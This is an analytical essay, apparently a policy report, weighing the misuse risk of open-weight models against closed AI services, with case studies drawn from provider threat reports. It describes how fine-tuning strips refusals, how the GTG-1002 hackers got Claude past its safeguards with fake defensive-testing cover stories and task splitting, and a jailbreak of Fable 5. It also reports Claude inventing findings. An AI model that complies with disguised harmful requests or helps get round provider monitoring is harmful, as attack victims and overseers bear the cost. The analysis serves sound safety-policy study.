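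According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the company sells access to many of the same OpenAI models and offers a wider choice. It has also kept older models available. In *Fine-tune gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini only on Microsoft Foundry*, davevoutila (2026) announced that Microsoft would be the only company offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o from April.

Customers have even fewer options for fine-tuning Anthropic's models. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. When Amazon opened this service to all customers, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described it as the only fully managed way to fine-tune a Claude model. If that is still true, customers can't fine-tune any of Anthropic's current models.

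Google has been more generous and has offered fine-tuning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025, through Google Cloud. A customer using a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in a commercial product could not yet move to a tuned successor, and asked *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*. Google may have added newer models since then.

For a company deciding whether to publish its best model, the realistic closed alternative is therefore usually an API without fine-tuning. An attacker who wants to add abilities would probably also do better starting with a recent open model than with Claude 3 Haiku.

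### What a provider can still control

Earlier studies give little reason to trust that these services preserve a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that a little fine-tuning through OpenAI's service could undo much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training. Halawi and colleagues found in 2024 that training data could undo GPT-4's safeguards even if each example looked harmless. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models fine-tuned through such services went from refusing almost every harmful request to scoring over 80% for harmfulness.

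The providers may have improved their checks since then, but those results show that a customer could sometimes make a closed model as likely to comply with harmful requests as an altered open one. The provider still had some control, because the tuned model stayed on its computers.

The provider of a closed service sees the training data before fine-tuning begins and can reject it. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was the company's most advanced model for fine-tuning, describes checks on both the training data and the tuned model's outputs.

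The provider of a closed service can test a fine-tuned model before the customer may use it. OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, violence, sexual content and advice on illegal acts, and blocks the model if it gives too many bad answers in any category. These tests measure whether the model will give harmful answers, not whether training has made it better at biology or hacking, so a model could pass them all and still be considerably more dangerous than before.

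Google Cloud's guide *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional evaluation that customers can use to check the quality of a tuned model. The evaluation helps customers who want a better product, but it doesn't protect against a customer who tunes the model for harmful tasks.

Filters can still catch harmful answers from a model that no longer refuses harmful requests. Murphy and colleagues thought a simple output filter would have stopped the attacks they used, but warned that it wouldn't guarantee safety against more sophisticated ones. They complained that developers "barely seem to be even trying" to defend these models. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains that its filters block harmful output without directly influencing the model's behaviour. This separation helps if Google applies the filters to tuned models, because training the model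 doesn't change the filters.

Microsoft runs filters and abuse detection around the OpenAI models it hosts. Customers can adjust the default safety policies, so the protection also depends on how much Microsoft lets them change.

The provider also knows which account uploaded the data and trained the model, so it can investigate that account if the model's answers look suspicious, even if the customer used a false name. Microsoft lets a customer's organisation decide which employees may deploy a fine-tuned model, but this does more to protect the organisation from its own staff than to protect the public.

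Finally, the provider can shut down a fine-tuned model, and the customer can't save a copy beforehand because they never receive the weights. OpenAI removes fine-tuned models when it retires the models they are based on, and it reserves the right to retire models early for safety reasons.

### Why harmless-looking data is hard to screen

A provider that checks the training data could stop a dangerous model before it exists, but it would have to predict what the model will learn, and the content of the examples only roughly indicates that.

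Fine-tuning that adds ability is harder to recognise. The data that would teach a model to find mistakes in a dangerous laboratory procedure may be ordinary descriptions of laboratory mistakes, which a vaccine company would have good reasons to train on. Wallace and colleagues note that dangerous abilities can also be a by-product of training for general science or legitimate security work. A reviewer could therefore find nothing wrong with any of the training examples and still approve a more dangerous model.

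Screening out data that makes a model more willing to help with harmful tasks is difficult for a different reason. Microsoft (2026) warns that safety training can be more fragile than developers assume and that small amounts of data can affect it, so a screener that misses only a few bad examples may still let through enough to weaken it. The work of Halawi and colleagues shows that a collection of examples can also have an effect that no single example reveals. Ordinary customers can even weaken a model's refusals by accident, using data that contains nothing for a screener to find.

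Stricter screening would catch more attackers, but it would also turn away biologists and security companies, who have some of the best reasons to want a specialised model. Providers would do better to test the tuned model and monitor how the customer uses it. For models with dangerous abilities, those tests should cover biology and hacking as well as refusals. Murphy and colleagues go further and argue that developers should evaluate every fine-tunable model, open or closed, as if its refusals were gone.

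### How much of the gap these services close

Fine-tuning through closed services seems to have done more to make models willing to help with harmful tasks than to make them better at those tasks. Most services offer training on example answers, which OpenAI recommends for tasks such as classification, translation and producing a particular format. When Wallace and colleagues tried this kind of training on hacking, it didn't improve gpt-oss. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, using OpenAI's best internal methods. Microsoft offers a form of reinforcement learning for o4-mini and GPT-5, but it limits which models, methods and data customers can use, while someone with the weights can change all three.

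The table below extends the earlier worked example to services that lose some of their safeguards, using the same invented figures. As before, fine-tuning doubles a skilled actor's chance of success and leaves novices unaffected. Publishing the weights causes 2.50 units of expected harm in every row.

| What the closed provider offers | Harm if closed | Added risk of opening |
| --- | --- | --- |
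| No fine-tuning | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Fine-tuning, with refusals and filters intact | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Fine-tuning that lets skilled actors escape refusals and filters | 1.34 | 1.16 |
| The same, but novices can also escape them | 1.63 | 0.87 |

Even the worst service in the table closes only a bit more than half the gap, because the provider still catches some of the people who misuse its models. The last row also somewhat overstates the risk from novices, because an attacker who has tuned a closed model can't post the weights for others to download. Anyone he lets use it has to go through his account, where heavy or suspicious use may attract attention.

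The first row usually applies to the best closed models, because customers can't fine-tune them at all. OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning moves its older models towards that row too. Closed versions are safer without fine-tuning, so publishing the same weights adds more risk.

Microsoft's service could help replace these invented figures with real ones. It offers fine-tuning of gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model in OpenAI's open release, which anyone can also download and train privately. Researchers could fine-tune the model through the service and on a private machine, using the same training data and budget, then compare how willing and able the two versions are to do harmful tasks and record how often Microsoft notices. Microsoft's checks wouldn't stop an attacker, who could download gpt-oss-20b instead, but the experiment would measure how much a provider's checks hinder harmful fine-tuning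 of a single model.

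## Use that no provider can observe

A provider that answers a harmful request can still catch the customer later, because it can examine everything the account has done. The developer has nothing to examine when someone runs a downloaded model on their own machines. The earlier worked example used invented figures for how often monitoring stops people, and most of the real evidence comes from what providers have chosen to publish about the people they caught.

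### What a provider can learn from many requests

Refusals and most filters judge one conversation at a time, so people hide a harmful project by breaking it into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One Iranian actor used Claude to build spying software. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less effective when the actor split the work into ordinary web-development tasks. A Russian buyer evading European export controls asked mostly for price quotes and tender documents, which many legitimate firms also need.

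A provider can combine weak evidence from many requests into strong evidence, whereas a model deciding whether to refuse a single request can't use the pattern. Suppose one customer in 100,000 is an attacker, and attackers are twice as likely as other customers to make a certain kind of request. One such request is very weak evidence. Ten independent ones multiply the odds that the customer is an attacker by about 1,000, to roughly 1 in 100, and twenty raise them to about 10 to 1. Real requests aren't independent, since a professional security tester may make all twenty, so the provider's suspicion should grow more slowly than this.

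Over two weeks in April 2026, a Chinese company used Claude on its network of dating apps to write about 2.36 million messages for more than 4,700 invented people, while the apps told users that everyone on them was human. Each chat looked like ordinary role-play, and nothing in it showed that the company was charging a deceived person for messages.

Attackers can also spread the work over several accounts, so providers look for links between accounts, such as shared internet addresses. Providers can then ban the whole group, warn victims, and tell the authorities and other AI companies. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts and sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It had banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous six months, according to the January edition. The ban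 totals are a poor measure of dangerous misuse because they include people who broke other rules, such as the ban on using Claude from certain countries.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group directed several copies of Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

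The hackers got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for security firms doing defensive tests, and by using software that split each attack into tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Their sustained activity eventually led to their detection, which SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, puts within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. It made the campaign public on 13 November.

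Two weeks is a long time for an automated attacker, though SANS exaggerates the speed of this one when it writes of thousands of requests per second. Anthropic reports thousands of requests at peak times and a sustained rate of several operations per second. The bans came too late to prevent some thefts, and there is evidence that the group had passed its access to some networks on to other teams. Banning a Claude account doesn't remove a back door already in a victim's network, so the warnings to victims may have mattered more than the bans.

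With a private copy of the same model, the group wouldn't have needed its cover story or had to hide from Anthropic. Its other tools were mostly open-source hacking programs joined by its own software, so Claude was the one major component that a company could take away. No provider would have been monitoring the model's use and noticed the campaign, so the victims would have had to discover the intrusions themselves. The group would still have had to check Claude's work, because Claude sometimes invented findings and claimed to have passwords that didn't work.

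### The biological research disclosed in 2026

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (Combs, 2026, *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*). The people were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. Their research is worrying, but it could also lead to vaccines or medicines, and nobody has shown that any of it was part of a weapons programme.

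| Research | What the safeguards did | What Anthropic learned from monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Blocked the requests | A hidden platform was serving dozens of life scientists |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models | One researcher had exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks |
| How poxviruses evade immunity | Let Claude draft a whole grant application in about an hour | The account was a reseller with more than a dozen customers |
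| Animal venoms | Let most of the work through | The work belonged to a state-supported programme |
| Redesigned toxins | Let most of the work through | The researcher wanted progress reports kept vague |

The chikungunya case has the clearest timeline. In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The work was planned for a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that hid its users' locations and sent their requests to Claude. By the end of the month, Anthropic had banned the accounts, helped take down the relay networks, and informed the authorities and other AI companies. The platform's operator was back within days and then changed the platform to send sensitive biology requests to more permissive models. Claude continued to help edit the chikungunya research.

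Anthropic doesn't say how long the platform had been running before May, so the delay is unknown. Anthropic discovered the bird flu researcher only after weeks of use. In May, it also banned the researchers in the last two cases for using Claude from countries where it isn't available.

Private copies would have helped some of the five projects more than others. The chikungunya team would have got answers to the requests that the filter blocked. The bird flu researcher could have used a much stronger model than the old and small ones that Anthropic's filters left available, which gave mostly clerical help with data and planning. In the other three cases, Claude had already given most of the help requested, so a private copy would mainly have kept the work secret. That secrecy would still have been a loss, because Anthropic could tell governments about research they might not have known of.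 But a ban doesn't take away anyone's virus samples or laboratory, and there is no evidence that any of the five projects stopped.

### What the published cases leave out

Providers publish reports of the misuse they catch. Anthropic also sells closed models and benefits when its monitoring looks useful. None of these reports gives the share of misuse that the company detects, and it could have a few striking successes while detecting only a very small share.

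The 2026 report includes some embarrassing delays. A French-speaking activist used access keys stolen from other customers to run a month-long hacking campaign against European political organisations. Criminals used another stolen key for about three weeks. Stolen keys make the activity look like the rightful owner's, so a provider has more difficulty connecting it to the person responsible. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic only after outside investigators sent a tip. Monitoring can therefore miss misuse for weeks, though these cases can't establish how often it misses misuse permanently.

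Outsiders have also had trouble checking the claims. According to CyberScoop, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the GTG-1002 report contained no technical traces of the attack and that the techniques were already familiar. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, published by the University of Melbourne, adds that without such traces other organisations couldn't tell whether the same hackers had attacked them. The criticism was fair, and Anthropic's 2026 report does give internet addresses and other traces for many of its hacking cases. It doesn't name the institutions or countries in its biological cases, to protect the scientists, so readers have to take those cases largely on trust.

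Another weakness is that a provider can decide to monitor less. Representative Greg Casar, quoted by Common Dreams, objected that the country is "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction".

A regulator could measure the detection rate by having testers secretly run realistic misuse projects on ordinary accounts and recording how many the provider notices, and how soon. Until someone does this, any estimate of how much risk is added by losing the provider's monitoring is mostly a guess.

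### People who return or go elsewhere

The chikungunya platform was not unusual. A man producing fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, which was copying Claude's abilities on a huge scale. Alibaba quickly moved to a second set of accounts.

Bans still reduce harm when people can evade them, but by less. Suppose that in the worked example half of the people whom monitoring stops come back and carry on undetected. Expected harm under closed access rises from 0.50 to 0.61, and the added risk of open weights falls from 1.05 to 0.94. If everyone came back effortlessly, monitoring would prevent no harm. But returning users need new identities and sometimes new relay networks, and each attempt gives the provider another chance to notice them.

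Some people go to another provider instead. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic each caught the same actor, who was apparently using both companies' models. At a US House of Representatives hearing on GTG-1002 in December 2025, Representative Josh Brecheen predicted that attackers shut out of American models would find other ways to get the technology. According to Axios, Anthropic's Logan Graham asked at the same hearing for fast, confidential channels for companies to warn the government and one another. Such channels would make it harder to move between closed providers, but they can't stop anyone from using a private copy of a model.

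People refused by a closed model can fall back on a local one, as a Chinese influence operation may have done. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a user who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. The user, whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement, later asked it to edit a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's status reports also mentioned locally run Chinese models such as DeepSeek, according to CyberScoop, which thinks the group probably used a different model to prepare the campaign.

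OpenAI learned all this only because the user came back to ChatGPT with the paperwork. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes members of another influence operation who also exposed themselves, by having ChatGPT polish their work reports. Closed providers can therefore discover some misuse of open models, but only when the people responsible are careless enough to use closed models too.

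A consultant in Mali used Claude to write software for a state surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with the programming but didn't affect the surveillance, because the finished system ran on local models inside the country.

### Customers who leave no records, and the cost to privacy

Some business customers buy closed access under zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store their conversations. The chikungunya platform used such a service to hide its users' requests, and those users kept reaching Claude through similar arrangements after the bans. A filter can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can search past conversations for a pattern. The objection is largely right here, because use without retention is closer to private use than the word "closed" suggests, although the provider can still cut the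 customer off. Anthropic now argues that offering advanced biological abilities safely requires storing some data and checking who the customer is.

A company that retains conversations can read what people tell it, including unpublished research by scientists who may have done nothing wrong. Monitoring also produces mistaken bans. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. This figure isn't the error rate for all bans, because many people with fake accounts never appeal and some innocent people probably give up.

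None of this makes open weights less risky, but it gives a dissident, for example, a real reason to want them.

### Open models on other people's computers

Many people use open models through a host, and they are then visible to the host.

| How someone uses the model | Who could read the conversations | What a ban takes away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed model, usual terms | The provider, at the time and later | That account's access |
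| Closed model, no retention | The provider, only at the time | That account's access |
| Open model through a host's interface | The host | That host's service |
| Open model on a rented server | Normally only the user | The server |
| Open model on the user's own machines | Only the user | Nothing |

A host could do nearly everything a closed provider does. Microsoft's abuse detection for OpenAI's models shows that a company can monitor the use of a model it didn't make. Other companies have kept records of use, though for profit. Anthropic accuses Xiaomi of saving its own users' conversations and replaying them through Claude to produce training data, and says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from vendors who had collected them through apps and routing services. It also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude. It says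 these requests included surveillance footage from a user who was probably connected to the Chinese military, and working passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic competes with these companies, but if its accusations are accurate, even people with military secrets can be badly wrong about who sees what they send to a rented model.

These companies were collecting data to improve their products, and a host that keeps transcripts for that purpose may never search them for criminal use. Even a conscientious host can monitor only its own customers, so an attacker can choose a host that doesn't look, or run the model without a host.

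Host monitoring would probably work best on novices, who are less likely to have the hardware to run a large model. If half of the novices in the worked example used a host that monitored as well as the closed provider, the added risk would fall from 1.05 to 0.90. Skilled actors who wanted to hide their use would run the model privately.

### Deterrence, and the evidence that remains

Monitoring could also prevent harm by deterring attackers. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers who used closed models risked exposing their methods and targets to anyone who later read the logs, and that this risk had helped to limit their use of AI. He thinks Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, removed this deterrent, because attackers could run a nearly equivalent model on eight high-end chips "in a warehouse somewhere". He also expects criminals to start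 selling access to such models, so their customers would not even have to buy the chips.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. The scientists in Anthropic's biological cases used anonymous addresses and rented American servers, so they evidently cared about being observed, but they still used Claude. Spies, criminals and activists did too, in cases running into August 2026. A reader replying to Saxe was surprised that attackers hadn't taken up DeepSeek's V4 models as much as Claude's coding tool, and suggested that big models are hard to run privately and that companies that host them might be watching. That may be true, but attackers who did switch to private models would be the hardest to count.

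The worked example ignores deterrence because it assumes that the same number of people attempt misuse with open weights as with closed access. If privacy led to a fifth more attackers of each type, expected harm with open weights would rise from 1.55 to 1.86, and the added risk would rise from 1.05 to 1.36.

Attackers with private models still leave traces outside a provider's logs, including in their victims' network records. In July 2026, Microsoft described a method that Russian spies were using to steal data through hotel wifi, two months before Anthropic published its account of the same group. Criminals in another of Anthropic's cases carelessly exposed the address of one of their servers. The attackers' machines may hold even more evidence. During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude kept detailed files of the systems it had found and the passwords it had stolen, and a private model used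 the same way would leave such files on its owner's disks.

But investigators have to identify and reach those machines before the owner wipes them, and American police are unlikely to seize a computer from a Chinese state hacking group. The attack has usually happened by the time investigators reach them. Early biological research may leave even less to find, because there is no victim whose records could alert investigators. They would have to rely on informants, purchases, publications or laboratory inspections, and a plan discussed only with a private model might not show up in any of these.

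## Access that cannot be withdrawn

A closed provider can ban a user, repair a safeguard for everyone, or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up all three powers over downloaded copies. Unlike a ban, repair and withdrawal also affect users the provider has never noticed. They matter most when someone learns after release that a model is more dangerous than its developer thought.

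### Repairing a safeguard for everyone

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). The episode took less than three weeks. Because the classifier runs on the provider's side, it covers every user, including anyone who had found the same technique and not reported it.

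The 99% is Anthropic's own figure and applies to one technique. Because of the repair, the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so these users get weaker help rather than none. A provider can keep adjusting how much the classifier blocks for as long as it hosts the model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its safeguards again when it released Fable 5.1 in September.

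Developers rely partly on monitoring to repair a model's safeguards. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks, and CBS News notes that the company used what it learned from banned accounts to strengthen its safeguards. Developers get no such evidence from people who run a model privately.

A safer version of an open model reaches only the people who choose to install it.

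### What the power to act later is worth

Tests before release can't reveal everything a model might later do. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that this more than doubled the model's score on a test of building exploits. GLM-5.2 had been available to download since June. A group with similar skill, data and computing power could have tried the same thing, and Z.ai could not have taken the weights back.

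The power to act on such a discovery lowers expected harm under closed access by roughly

$$V = p \, d \, w \, L$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model has a serious danger nobody knew about at release, and $d$ is the chance that the provider then learns of it. $w$ is the chance that the provider responds effectively, and $L$ is the harm its response prevents. Publishing the weights gives up the power to withdraw access, so $V$ is part of the added risk.

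Suppose the earlier worked example runs for two years, with a 20% chance that, six months after release, someone finds a way to make each success by a skilled actor ten times as harmful. Expected harm under closed access is 2.32 if the provider keeps the model available, but 0.85 if it withdraws the model as soon as the method is found. The power to withdraw therefore reduces expected harm by 1.47, which raises the added risk of open weights from about 3.3 to about 4.8. If the provider took another year to learn of the danger, the reduction would be only 0.49.

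The ability to withdraw access has no value if $d$, $w$ or $L$ is zero. An attacker who discovers a new danger will probably keep it secret, so the provider may never learn of it. Releasing the weights may help uncover such dangers because more people can study the model, but the developer can then no longer act on what they find.

The provider may also know about a danger and do nothing, especially if the product is popular. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had resisted the Trump administration's requests to pull Fable voluntarily. He may have been right about the risk, but the case shows that a provider that can withdraw a model may still choose not to.

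Finally, withdrawing access may come too late to prevent harm. A hacker who needs a model for three days may finish before anyone responds, and someone who has saved dangerous instructions still has them after losing access to the model.

Even withdrawing access quickly does little if attackers can switch to a similar model. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that well-resourced attackers may find substitutes sooner than small teams of defenders, in which case restriction can delay the defenders more. Restriction probably works best against opportunistic attackers, because they usually have the fewest alternatives.

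A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are published. Economists treat this kind of flexibility as an option that has value in itself. In the mathematical model of AI companies in *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025), firms make cheap, reversible patches often and costlier, less reversible changes rarely. The model concerns a firm's payoffs and reputation rather than public safety, but the reason for caution is similar. Waiting delays the benefits of open weights, so it is only worthwhile if the developer might learn something that would change its decision.

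### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic by letter to stop every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

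The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of a rule about "deemed exports". The law firm Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that giving a foreign national in the United States access to a controlled product counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day.

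Anthropic disabled what it called "a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" within hours of a government order, which is good evidence that access to a closed model can be withdrawn. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an item in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, describes this as the first time a government's intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model. If a developer of open weights had received the same order, every downloaded copy would have kept working. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help once weights are public, but only "at the right chokepoints". With a closed model, the provider's own service is an obvious chokepoint.

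The suspension is much weaker evidence that withdrawal reduces harm. The order followed the Amazon report, not a finding that anyone had misused Fable. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If so, the suspension prevented little or no harm of that kind, because attackers could use those other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but the government did lift the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added the new classifier.

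Legitimate users lost Fable for 19 days. Notion, which makes workplace software, disabled it and moved customers' custom agents to Opus 4.8, according to IsDown's *Outage in Notion* (2026). Requests to Fable through the web-hosting company Netlify failed. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) lists the incident as resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before the model returned, so outage records understate how long the disruption lasted. Access to an older model probably reduced the disruption for many customers.

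Partners that used Mythos 5 for defensive security also lost access. On 26 June, the government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use it again, but other partners waited longer. The estimate of harm should include this loss, because some defenders lost their best tool while attackers kept the tools they had. After Fable returned, some users complained that it blocked basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before.

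The power to withdraw a model is itself a risk, because a government or company can use it for bad reasons. Commey's model allows for one-off losses from closed access, including political capture and the failure of a service that many people depend on. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the order, and *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* argues that such restrictions make capable open models more attractive. A government that withdraws closed models too readily could therefore drive users to open ones, which it can't withdraw.

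Clear standards would reduce this risk. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack they help with
- how easily someone can turn them into a real attack
- how easily others can obtain them

According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. The proposal includes a commitment to start work on mitigations immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but no conditions under which the company would withdraw a model.

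### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai tried to gain some of the benefits of closed access before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished its security assessments and strengthened its safeguards. Baptista and Chen report that only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions and a paid API while the weights were still pending, so some ordinary customers seem to have had access as well as the selected partners. Z.ai released the weights on 25 August, which noze says was three days ahead of schedule.

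Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for a delay before. Concordia AI has worked with Z.ai on risk management, so Wagner is not an independent observer. Still, the delay shows that a developer of open models can treat publishing a model's weights as a separate decision from launching the model.

Z.ai could still have cancelled the release during those 11 days. But it had announced a date before completing its assessments, which suggests it didn't expect to find a reason to stop. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach in which demonstrated safety determines how openly a developer shares a model. Under that approach, the wait would depend on test results rather than a date set in advance.

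A delay can also give defenders a head start, but only if they finish protecting themselves before the weights become public and before attackers obtain a comparable model elsewhere. Under Commey's assumptions, the chance of this for a typical defender is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the length of the delay in years, $\mu$ is the rate at which defenders finish, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute. Commey's baseline for $\lambda$ is 0.95 a year, an average wait of about 1.05 years. The table uses that figure with two invented speeds for defenders.

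| Average time defenders need | Two-week delay | Six-month delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One month | 36% | 93% |
| Three months | 14% | 74% |

Even the two-week figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes some defenders finish almost immediately. If finding a flaw, writing a fix and getting users to install it always took more than two weeks, the chance of finishing in time would be zero. Axios reports Z.ai's claim that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. If that is true, the models help defenders, but finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix.

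### Partial substitutes for recall

Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. A developer in this position can still ask hosting sites to remove the files, set conditions in a licence, or publish a better model and hope that people switch.

Removal becomes less effective as copies spread. By 2 September, eight days after the release, other people had converted GLM-5.3 into several formats that need less memory. One set of converted copies had 74,544 downloads, so deleting Z.ai's original page would have left many other copies. A hosting site could search for the copies and remove them too, but there is little evidence about how well a determined effort would work.

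The licence for GLM-5.3 lets almost anyone use, alter and sell the model. Its one added condition applies to companies that offer the model to others as a service and, with their affiliates, have revenue above $10 billion in any 12 consecutive months. They must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. This gives Z.ai some influence over the largest hosts, which have assets and reputations to protect. Smaller hosts and private users need no review, and criminals can ignore the licence.

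The condition also applies to only one of the two models that Z.ai released, the full GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters. The figure of 320 billion given earlier is for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which has a standard MIT licence that does not require a review. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times.

New models can draw users away from an old one, but they can't force anyone to switch. When Anthropic retired two older Claude models, applications built on them had to migrate or stop working, as AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* explains. Organisations running open models on their own machines faced no such deadline. This helps a hospital that wants to keep a working system, but it also helps someone misusing an old model.

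A safer successor may also be a poor replacement for recall. Most people will move to a better model for ordinary work, but those who want fewer refusals have a reason to stay with GLM-5.2 or look for an altered copy of GLM-5.3. On Hugging Face, users started discussions of GLM-5.3 titled "More refusals than 5.2" and "Safety Maxxed to oblivion", though two complaints don't establish that the new model refuses more.

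## High-volume use without a provider's limits

A closed provider restricts how much customers can use a model. Rate limits cap the number of requests or tokens that an account can send in a minute or a day. Many providers also cap monthly spending and raise the cap as a customer builds a payment history. Billing requires a working payment method, and account checks may require a phone number or proof of identity. These measures exist mainly to share out scarce computing power and avoid unpaid bills, but they also hinder an attacker who needs millions of outputs. Someone who runs downloaded weights avoids all of them but has to supply the computing power.

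### Harms that depend on volume

Volume matters most when each attempt costs little and is almost certain to fail. A phishing email that fools one person in 10,000 is still profitable to someone who sends a million. Spam works the same way, and so does covert political posting, where most posts reach nobody. An attacker who doesn't care which company he breaks into can scan thousands of systems for the same software flaw. Biological weapons are different because many mediocre answers from a model can't replace a good one.

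Mass scanning doesn't always need a language model. Anthropic describes a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and access keys, using an ordinary scanning program on ten rented servers. But after breaching a software company, another affiliate collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test attack code. Heavy use of a model can therefore help with the work around a scan even if ordinary software does the scanning.

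### Cheaper, unlimited and unseen

How cheap, unlimited and private it is to run an open model depends on where the model runs. These are separate properties, although people often claim all three at once.

| Where the open model runs | Cheaper than a closed interface? | Free of other people's limits? | Unseen? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A host's interface | Often | No, the host sets its own | No |
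| Rented chips | Only if they stay busy | Partly, because the rental company controls supply and payment | Usually |
| The user's own machines | Only after heavy use | Yes, up to what the machines can do | Yes |

Users without a provider's limits are still limited by their hardware. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 753 gigabytes at one byte each. A machine with eight chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, can hold them with some room left for the text it is processing. Such a machine typically costs a few hundred thousand dollars, so most people would have to rent one.

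### What a million messages cost

A rough example shows how much money self-hosting saves. Suppose someone wants a million messages, each tailored to its recipient, and makes these assumptions:

- Each message needs 500 tokens of input (instructions and a few facts about the recipient) and 200 tokens of output. The model does no extra reasoning, every message is usable, and nobody gets a discount.
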